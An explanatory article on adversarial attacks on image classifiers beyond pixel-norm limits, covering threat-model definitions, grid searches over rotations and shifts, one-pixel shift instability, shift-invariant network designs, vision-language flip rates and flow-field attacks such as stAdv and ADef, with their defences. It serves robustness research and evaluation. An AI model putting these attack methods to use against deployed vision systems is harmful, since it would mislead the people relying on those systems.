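# Adversarial examples beyond Lp bounds: spatial, semantic and unrestricted attacks on image classifiers

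## What Lp bounds measure and which images they leave out

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, or made from scratch, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person would still label it correctly. The best-known kind for image classifiers is a photograph with faint noise added. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the focus on small changes to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. That team slightly changed the pixels of an image that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then gave it a different label, though the two images typically looked the same to a person. A rotation of a few degrees, a smooth deformation, a new colour or a picture redrawn by a generative model can also cause a classifier to mislabel an image that people still recognise.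 These changes are large when measured pixel by pixel, and the standard way of testing classifiers leaves them out.

### The classifier and its attacker

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, which here run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image of the same size has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

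Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model gives image x a low score for its correct label y. The gradient of the loss gives its rate of change with respect to each parameter or pixel. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to decide how to adjust them. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases.

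An attacker needs the model itself to compute that gradient directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access lacks that knowledge, but may be able to send the model a limited number of images, see its probabilities or only its predicted class, or have the training data. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses the terms differently, classing an attack that queries the model as grey-box and keeping "black-box" for attacks built entirely on a substitute model. A reader comparing two black-box results should therefore check what the attacker could do in each.

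Carlini and colleagues advise testing defences with white-box access, following the old security principle that a defender should not rely on the algorithm staying secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that white-box access was still the most common setting in the robustness literature because it permits the strongest attacks.

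### Distances, budgets and adversarial training

The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone who may replace the whole image can make the model output whatever they like. Most work sets that limit with an Lp norm. For an original image x and an altered image x′, the Lp distance is

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = ( Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

where i runs over all the numbers in the image. With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single number. Some papers also use "L0", the count of pixels that differ. All images within a fixed distance, the budget ε, of the original make up an Lp ball.

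A common L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

The standard search inside the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside it.

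Adversarial training runs such a search during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the images the attack produces.

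On CIFAR-10 in 2017, their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of white-box PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training had reached 95.2% on unaltered images. The attack was much less effective without direct access to the adversarially trained network. Seven steps of white-box PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attack prepared on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. These figures are historical, and even then the team called the result "far from satisfactory".

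PGD finds a harmful change but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value. The formula also covers only the changes in S. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, but they used the L∞ ball as a stand-in and left richer notions of similarity to future work.

### Shifting an image by one pixel

An artificial example shows how poorly an Lp ball can stand in for the set of images that look the same to a person. Suppose a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has columns one pixel wide that alternate between black and white. If it is shifted one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapped round to the front, a person still sees the same fine grating. But every black pixel is now white and every white pixel black, so all 1,024 pixel values have changed by 1. The L∞ distance is 1, against the usual budget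 of 8/255, or about 0.03. The L2 distance is √1024 = 32, whereas changing every pixel by the full L∞ budget gives an L2 distance of only about 1.0.

A larger budget does not help, because the shifted grating is the exact negative of the original, and no image of that size is further from it. An L∞ ball large enough to include the shifted grating therefore includes every possible image. Much smaller budgets are also a problem. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

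An Lp norm measures the differences between pixels at the same position in two images. When an image is shifted, the resulting distance therefore depends on the contrast between neighbouring pixels and hardly at all on how far the image moved. For example, shifting an image of a blank wall by ten pixels produces an Lp distance of zero.

Slightly rotating or shifting a real photograph produces smaller Lp distances than doing the same to a grating, but the distances can still be large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32 by 32 colour photographs, a dog and a horse, that earlier work had slightly rotated and shifted until a network misclassified them. The L∞ distances from the originals were at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the L2 distances were at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43.

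Colour changes can also exceed a small Lp bound and still be hard to notice. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) distinguish additive changes, where each pixel gets its own δ, from functional ones, where a single rule f maps every pixel value to a new value. If f makes the whole picture somewhat darker, every pixel may change by far more than 8/255, but the change is hard to notice because edges and shading stay in place, whereas independent changes of that size would cover the picture in heavy noise.

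A small Lp distance is not necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient depends on how large a distance is allowed. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people to label images that were unaltered, altered to fool only a network, or altered to mislead people too. People correctly labelled 91% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 36% of those altered to mislead them at an L∞ distance of 0.1. At an L2 distance of 6, the figures were 93% and 57%. When a member of the team changed about 4.5% of the pixels in handwritten digits by hand, people's accuracy fell from 95% to 3%.

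Those budgets are large (0.1 is roughly three times 8/255), and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller ones. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which proposes a learned distance in place of pixel norms, treats the common L2 and L∞ threat models as almost entirely within the set of changes people cannot see. "Sufficient but not necessary" is therefore a fair summary for small budgets, provided someone has checked the budget on the dataset in question. Researchers often skipped this check. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

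Lp balls are still a reasonable test because they are precise and anyone can check whether an image lies inside one. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model which fails against Lp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Failing an Lp test is therefore informative, but passing one doesn't show whether the model can correctly classify a rotated photograph.

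### What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example

An unrestricted adversarial example is not defined by an Lp budget in pixel space. Beyond that, researchers disagree about what the term covers.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the broad definition. An adversarial example is any image x for which the label people give, o(x), differs from the model's prediction, f(x). It needs no source image, and examples inside an Lp ball are a special case. The paper describes an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign, with a different font and size that drivers still recognise, instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

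One definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the image to look realistic to people. *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023) goes further and requires the image to be a natural sample from its class. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi drop the realism requirement and require only that people and the model disagree on the label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a similar criterion, in which human judges had to agree unanimously on the label.

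Taken literally, the broad definition also covers an ordinary test photograph that the model misclassifies without any attack. A tester who uses this definition should therefore report the model's error rate on unaltered images alongside the attack's success rate.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, wanted something stricter. They begin with a source image that has exactly one correct label, which the model predicts correctly, and a transformation that no Lp bound in pixel space characterises. The altered image must then meet three conditions:

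1. People most often give it the same label as the original.
2. The model gives it a different label from the one people give.
3. The average human rating of how modified it looks differs from the average for original images by no more than a tolerance Δ, which they set at 0.2.

The third condition compares ratings against the distribution the originals came from, not against each altered image's own source. A blue car repainted red may therefore pass because red cars are common, even if people can tell the two images apart side by side. The altered image does not have to look like a good photograph either, and it can be old and blurry if the source images are. Because the ratings are averaged over images drawn from that distribution, the condition is better suited to judging a whole attack than a single image.

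Whether an attack's changes to an image must go unnoticed depends on the attacker being considered. Sharif and colleagues argue for this requirement because if an airport guard notices a disguise, ordinary measures can stop the wearer, whatever the face-recognition system outputs. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attacks and found no compelling case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from its original. They give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and viewers accept the visible changes because they want the stream to stay up.

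The two cases differ in whether someone who would object sees the image before the model's decision takes effect. Condition 3 excludes attacks that work when no such person sees the image, but omitting the condition overstates the threat when one does.

The table shows whether some typical cases meet each definition. The entries are based on the loosest form of the broad definition and on the assumption that the model misclassifies each image while people still label it correctly.

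| Image | Broad definition | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise within an L∞ budget of 8/255 | Counts | Excluded: an Lp bound defines the change |
| Photograph shifted by a pixel or two | Counts | Counts if raters notice nothing |
| Car repainted in a plausible colour | Counts | Counts if raters notice nothing |
| Dog turned bright green | Counts | Excluded: the change is obvious |
| Conspicuous patch pasted beside the object | Counts | Excluded: the patch is obvious |
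| New image from a generative model, with no source | Counts | Excluded: there is no original |

The green dog is a borderline case for Song and colleagues, because it may not look realistic. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi use the patch to distinguish the broad threat model from one limited to imperceptible changes, because a patch can be clearly visible without changing the true class.

### What a tester has to fix first

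A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Carlini and colleagues warn that without one, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute. There is no default threat model outside the Lp ball, so the tester has to write down five choices before running any attack.

The first is the family of changes, which may be rotations, smooth deformations, recolourings, edits by a generative model, or some combination. Results for one family do not necessarily hold for another. Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small changes to all pixels does not protect against small rotations.

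Each family of attacks measures the size of a change in its own unit, such as degrees, pixels of displacement or distance in a colour space, and no Lp budget converts one unit into another. The limit has to be tight enough that the image's correct label stays the same, which should be checked on the actual images.

The tester must also decide whether the attacker starts from a given source image. If so, the original label is usually still correct after a small change. Otherwise, the attacker may submit any image, and someone has to label each one.

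A description of the attacker's access needs to state how many queries the attacker can make, what the model returns, and whether the attacker knows about the defence, in addition to labelling the attack "white-box" or "black-box".

Last, the tester has to decide what to ask people about the images. Song and colleagues asked workers which digit or gender an image showed, while Fazlija and colleagues asked how modified an image looked. The bright green dog passes if people are asked which animal they see, but fails if they are asked how edited the image looks.

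## Finding the worst small rotation or translation

Three numbers describe any combined rotation and shift of an image: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Deformations that move each pixel separately need thousands. A tester can therefore try hundreds of rotations and shifts spread over the whole allowed range, which is impossible inside an Lp ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues did this with ordinary image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, later revised) and found that small rotations and shifts caused far more errors than a gradient search had revealed.

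### How the attack moves a pixel

Let (u, v) be the position of a pixel, measured from the centre of the image. The attacker rotates the image by an angle θ and then shifts it by δu and δv, which moves the pixel to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

If T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the transformed image, the attacker wants the three values that maximise the loss L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y).

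Suppose a pixel sits at (10, 0), and the attacker rotates the image by 30 degrees and shifts it by 3 pixels along u. The cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.866 and the sine is 0.5, so the rotation moves the pixel to about (8.66, 5), and the shift then moves it to about (11.66, 5).

An image has no pixel at position 11.66, so for each pixel of the new image, software usually finds the point in the original that would land there. The new pixel at (12, 5), for example, comes from about (10.29, −0.17), which lies between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, giving more weight to the closer ones. Here the weights are 59% for the pixel at (10, 0), 24% for (11, 0), 12% for (10, −1) and 5% for (11, −1). The weights vary continuously with the angle and the two shifts, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how the loss changes with each of these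 three parameters.

Rotating or shifting an image also pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves gaps elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with black in their main experiments. In other experiments, they filled the gaps with mirrored neighbouring pixels, or put a black border around every image beforehand so that none of the picture left the frame.

### Three ways to search

The team allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. The limit on shifts was 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels), and 24 pixels for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, here 299 by 299 pixels). A person can easily see a tilt of 30 degrees, so this threat model requires changes to preserve the image's label, not to be imperceptible.

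They compared three searches over this range:

- **Gradient search** starts from random values of the three parameters and takes 200 small steps that raise the loss. It needs white-box access.
- **Worst-of-k** draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. It needs only the model's outputs.
- **Grid search** tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations. It also needs only outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model is right on all 775.

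The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. The "one random draw" column shows what happens when nobody searches at all.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 80% | 73% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 63% | 20% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a 200-step gradient search lowered accuracy no more than a single random transformation did. Trying ten random transformations lowered it much more, and grid search lowered it the most on every dataset. A tester who ran only the gradient search on the CIFAR-10 network would have reported a robust accuracy of 63%, when the true figure was at most 3%.

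Even the grid search gives only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst rotation or shift, because it can miss harmful values between grid points. On ImageNet, neighbouring shifts in the grid are 12 pixels apart. Proving that no angle or shift in the range causes an error requires different methods.

Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did, and combining the two lowered it more than either alone. Grid search reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 66% with shifts only and to 25% with rotations only.

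Rotations and translations can push part of an object out of the frame, but this cannot be the main reason the classifier fails. Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on images with a black border, so that no transformation could remove any content, and grid search still reduced accuracy to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

### Why gradients fail here

Gradient search works well for Lp attacks because the loss inside an Lp ball is well behaved. In earlier experiments, searches from different starting points reached similarly high losses.

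Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and sideways shift for a few random images. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the model still classifies the image correctly. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction for the search. The team suspect that these obstacles are harder to get around because rotations and shifts have so few parameters.

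Rotations and translations have few parameters, so searching a grid of them is feasible. By contrast, a grid with five values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would have 5 to the power 3,072 points.

A network could misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again. Testing only the largest allowed rotation can therefore miss errors at smaller angles.

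Ten random draws do well because some images have many harmful transformations. Most images had only a few on the grid, but a significant share were misclassified on 20% or more of it. Ten independent draws miss every harmful transformation about 11% of the time if 20% of the transformations are harmful, and about 90% of the time if 1% are. In the second case, only a much denser search is likely to find one.

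### What training and voting recovered

The simplest defence is to augment the training data by rotating and shifting each image at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training, in which they drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower, whereas a full grid search at every step would have slowed it by a factor close to the number of transformations in the grid.

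The other defence needs no change to training. The system makes several randomly transformed copies of each image, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5%, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Models are more accurate on random transformations than on worst-case ones, and voting uses this difference by adding a random transformation to the one the attacker chose. The added transformation can also take the image outside the range the model was trained on. For example, an image that the attacker has rotated by 30 degrees may reach the model rotated by 45.

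The table shows accuracy under grid search, first without voting and then with it. "Wider range" means training used rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13%.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26%, 19% | 3%, 8% | 31%, 40% |
| Random augmentation | 96%, 95% | 59%, 70% | 33%, 44% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97%, 97% | 69%, 77% | 53%, 56% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 98%, 98% | 71%, 82% | 50%, 56% |

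Augmentation alone almost solved the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under attack by less than two points and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training over the same range raised accuracy under attack much more and left accuracy on unaltered images at 76%. Voting worked poorly with networks trained on few rotated images. It reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 80%, and slightly reduced the standard MNIST network's accuracy under attack.

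The gains also depended on how the tester filled the gaps. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated copies with black gaps was 60% accurate under grid search with black gaps, but 41% accurate when mirrored pixels filled them. Alternating between the two methods during training gave 57% with black gaps and 53% with mirrored pixels. A tester should therefore try at least one filling method that the developer did not train on.

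Adversarial training inside an L∞ ball gave little or no protection against rotations and translations. Under grid search, networks trained this way had an accuracy of 6% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST, where a standard network had 26%. When Engstrom and colleagues added PGD to the rotations and translations, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone. Robust accuracies measured separately for the two attacks therefore overstate a model's accuracy against an attacker who can use both, and training against both at once is a separate problem.

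### One-pixel shifts of newer models

These were ordinary networks of their day, and some researchers expected far larger training sets to remove the weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two models trained on such sets. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP learned from two billion images with captions. Both turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other software can use to classify the image or find similar ones.

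Shifman and Weiss used much smaller changes than Engstrom and colleagues, and made them closer to real camera movement. When a camera turns slightly, a thin strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. To imitate this, they resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 window, and moved the window by one pixel. Moving the window leaves no gaps to fill and needs no interpolation. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stays inside the window wherever the window moves.

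They measured stability in two ways. Under the class measure, an image is stable if its predicted class stays the same after the shift. Under the nearest-neighbour measure, it is stable if the original and shifted images have the same most similar picture, according to the representation, among about 1,300 others of the same class. They reported both measures for a random shift and for the worst shift.

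The table gives the share of images that were stable under one-pixel shifts. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to be insensitive to shifts.

| Model | Class, random shift | Class, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98% | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| OpenCLIP | 94% | 85% | 82% | 57% |
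| ConvNeXt-L | 98% | 94% | 86% | 66% |
| AFC | 99% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

Shifman and Weiss's best-known result, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the nearest-neighbour measure and is not a misclassification rate. All the candidate pictures belong to the same class, so a change of neighbour may only replace one photograph of a golf ball with another. That matters for image search, but the class measure is more relevant to testing a classifier. On that measure, DINOv2 was stable for 93% of images and OpenCLIP for 85%.

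A one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's predicted class on nearly 7% of images, and shifts of up to nine pixels raised the figure to 16%. The larger training sets didn't help much, since ConvNeXt-L was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on both measures.

### Networks built to ignore shifts

Another approach is to change the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting an image should only shift the output of the early layers. This stops being true when the network reduces the resolution, for example by keeping every second value in a row, because a one-pixel shift makes it keep the values it would otherwise have dropped. The grating of alternating black and white columns in the previous section is an extreme case. Keeping every second column produces an entirely black image, and doing the same after a one-pixel shift produces an entirely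 white one. Engineers call this distortion aliasing.

Vision transformers, the other main type of network, have a similar problem. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and a shift changes the contents of every patch.

One remedy is to smooth away fine detail before reducing the resolution. Another, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which values to keep by their content instead of their position, so that the same values survive after a shift by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared this method with their own design, which combines smoothing with a form of attention (the operation that mixes information between patches) that is unaffected by shifts. They tested both on a transformer called XCiT-Small:

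| Version | Accuracy | Same prediction, whole-pixel shift | Same prediction, half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Polyphase sampling fully handles whole-pixel shifts but loses much of its advantage at half-pixel shifts, because these create interpolated values that were not in the original image. The alias-free network handles both but needs more computation. When Michaeli and Soudry searched a grid of half-pixel shifts for the worst one, accuracy was 71.3% for the original network, 78.2% for the one with polyphase sampling and 81.1% for the alias-free one.

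All these figures are for cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side comes back on the other. A cyclic shift keeps every pixel, so a network can in principle give exactly the same output before and after. When a camera moves, some pixels leave the frame and new ones enter, so a proof for cyclic shifts does not apply.

AFC's predictions never change under cyclic shifts, but in Shifman and Weiss's test the worst one-pixel camera shift changed its predicted class on 3% of images and its nearest neighbour on 10%. It was still the most stable of the models they compared, but it was less accurate than DINOv2, scoring 75% on unaltered images against DINOv2's 84%.

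### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss proposed a remedy that works with any existing classifier and needs no retraining. The system scores every crop of a fixed size within the image. It then passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier, provided that this crop also scores higher than its eight immediate neighbours.

The same crop must always get the same score, but the score does not have to locate the object. One of the two scoring rules multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the result and takes a remainder. After a small shift, most of the original crops are still in the image, but in a different place. If the winning crop is one of them and no new crop beats it, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before.

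For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the attacker's chance of success is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

Shifman and Weiss used n = 224 and k = 140, which allows 85 crop positions in each direction. The image and its one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 different crops between them, and 83 × 83 of these appear in every version. If each of the 87 × 87 crops is equally likely to score best, the best-scoring crop appears in every version with probability (83/87)², or about 91%. The attacker therefore succeeds at most 9% of the time.

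That guarantee depends on the winning crop being equally likely to appear anywhere. It is also an average over images, so it does not prove that the prediction for a particular photograph is safe. It weakens quickly as shifts get larger, and at nine pixels it ensures stability for only 42% of images. It applies only to whole-pixel shifts.

In practice the method did better than the guarantee, because a good classifier often assigns the same class to two different crops. With the method, DINOv2 kept the same nearest neighbour under the worst one-pixel shift for 95% of images, up from 62%, and the same class for 99%, up from 93%. But the classifier receives less of the picture, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%, depending on the scoring rule. Shifman and Weiss describe the loss as about 1%, but ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell by around five points.

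### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, and answer in words. For these models, researchers usually report the flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the image does.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested several models with a fixed list of changes, including eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels left or right and rotations of 30 degrees each way on a canvas enlarged to keep the whole picture. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used the same shifts and angles on newer models. Neither paper drew the transformations at random or searched for the worst ones.

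The table gives two flip rates for each kind of change. "Copies" is the share of altered images that received a different answer from the original. "Images" is the share of originals with at least one altered copy that received a different answer. The first five rows come from Rosenfeld and colleagues and the last two from Wani and colleagues, who used a different set of questions.

| Model | Shift: copies | Shift: images | Rotation: copies | Rotation: images |
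|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10% | 23% | 17% | 23% |

The "images" columns are closer to a worst-case test than the other columns because they take the worst of eight shifts or two rotations. A denser search over the same range could find more flips but not fewer. Two angles are an especially small sample, given how scattered the harmful angles were in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

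Both teams also reported much higher totals for all their changes combined, at 93% of images for GPT-4o and 38% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Those totals include images with text such as "Answer 'Yes'" written across them, so they are weak evidence about shifts and rotations.

Rotation can also change the correct answer. Tilting a picture may matter if the question is whether a squirrel is climbing up, but not if it is whether the picture contains an elephant. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated the two kinds of question and rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the others changed as well. (Naming an image's orientation is a different task, which Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested separately.)

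A flip can also correct a mistake. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 27,944 shifted copies. The shift turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 694 cases and a wrong answer into a correct one in 618, so average accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points. Among 6,986 rotated copies, the counts were 390 and 262, and accuracy fell by about 1.8 points. Most of the instability therefore does not show up in average accuracy. An attacker who can try several shifts would use only the harmful ones, so the corrections would not offset them.

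## Deforming an image with a smooth flow field

A flow field gives every pixel its own displacement, whereas a rotation moves all pixels by a single rule. An attacker can therefore use a flow field to bend one stroke of a handwritten digit and leave the rest in place. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced an attack based on this idea, stAdv, in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. A 32-by-32-pixel image needs 2,048 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each of its 1,024 pixels. That is too many for a grid search, so stAdv is a white-box attack that uses gradients.

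### How stAdv builds an image

For each pixel i of the new image, at position (uᵢ, vᵢ), the flow field f holds a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ). The new pixel takes its value from the original image at

(uᵢ + Δuᵢ, vᵢ + Δvᵢ)

with bilinear interpolation when that point lies between pixels. Every new value is a mixture of up to four values from the original, so stAdv images seldom show the speckled noise of pixel attacks. The Lp distance can still be large, as it was for the shifted grating.

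The attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance and looks for the flow field that minimises

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term pushes the classifier towards class t. It uses the logits, which are the raw class scores before the model converts them into probabilities:

L_adv(f) = max( max over i ≠ t of gᵢ − gₜ, 0 )

Here gᵢ is the logit of class i for the deformed image. If class t has a logit of 4 and the highest logit among the other classes is 9, the loss is 5. The loss reaches zero when class t's logit matches that highest logit, and further deformation can't reduce it below zero.

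The second term is a penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently:

L_flow(f) = Σₚ Σ_q √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

where p runs over all pixels and q over the pixels directly above, below, left and right of p. The weight τ sets how much the penalty counts. Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in their main experiments. For some further examples they searched between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the value that deformed the image least. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the objective curves.

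### What the penalty limits

If the attacker shifts the whole image ten pixels to the right, all displacements are equal, so every difference in the sum is zero and so is the penalty. If instead one interior pixel moves by 1 while its four neighbours stay still, each of the four pairs has a difference of 1. The sum counts each pair twice, once from each pixel, so the penalty is 8.

Moving a 10-by-10 block of pixels by one pixel incurs a penalty of 80, because only the 40 pairs of neighboring pixels along its border have different displacements. Moving 100 scattered pixels by the same distance incurs a penalty of 800. The penalty therefore limits how unevenly pixels move, but not how far they move together.

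The penalty doesn't favour gradual changes in displacement over sudden jumps, so "smooth" is a loose description of the flow field. If the displacement along a row rises from 0 to 3 in one jump, the penalty for that row is 2 × 3 = 6. If it rises in ten steps of 0.3, the penalty is 2 × 10 × 0.3, which is also 6.

The weight doesn't define a fixed set of allowed images either. With τ = 0.05, moving the single pixel adds 0.4 to the objective, so the move lowers the objective overall if it narrows the gap between the logits by more than 0.4. A network whose logits are all ten times larger makes the same predictions, but the penalty is then only a tenth as large relative to the logit gap, so the attacker can deform the image more.

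### Success rates in 2018

The table shows how often stAdv made a network predict the chosen wrong class. A, B and C are small MNIST networks, and the other two are CIFAR-10 networks. The last two columns give the range over three kinds of adversarial training, all with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Pixel attacks" are two standard attacks limited to the same budgets.

| Network | stAdv, ordinary training | stAdv, adversarial training | Pixel attacks, adversarial training |
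|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.95% | 33–48% | 2–5% |
| B | 99.98% | 46–50% | 3–9% |
| C | 100.00% | 28–30% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-32 | 99.56% | 37–49% | 10–23% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 98.84% | 30–32% | 5–15% |

These defences helped much less against stAdv than against pixel attacks, but the comparison favours stAdv, which had no limit on how much it could deform an image. An attack without such a limit will succeed on almost any undefended network. In *SSTA* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues still measured a 100% success rate for stAdv on five ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers.

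Xiao and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. This restored the correct label for 45% to 50% of the stAdv images on CIFAR-10 and for 59% to 80% on MNIST. They then attacked the network and the averaging step together, and stAdv again succeeded nearly every time.

To test the images' realism, the team recruited 93 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each trial showed an original photograph and its stAdv version side by side for two seconds, then gave the worker unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Across 600 images and 2,740 answers, workers chose the stAdv version 47% of the time, with a stated margin of about two points. Perfectly realistic images would score 50%. However, workers saw each pair only briefly and didn't have to find an edit or name the object.

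### ADef, a step-by-step alternative

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, developed another flow attack independently. It has no penalty to balance against the loss. Each step looks for the smallest deformation that should carry the image to the boundary between two classes:

1. Measure the gap s by which the correct class leads a rival class, and the rate Dᵢ at which the gap would close if pixel i moved.
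2. Give each pixel the displacement s · Dᵢ / Σⱼ |Dⱼ|². If the classifier responded linearly, this would be the smallest field (in the least-squares sense) that closes the gap.
3. Smooth the field with a Gaussian filter, which averages each displacement with those nearby, and rescale it so that it should still close the gap.
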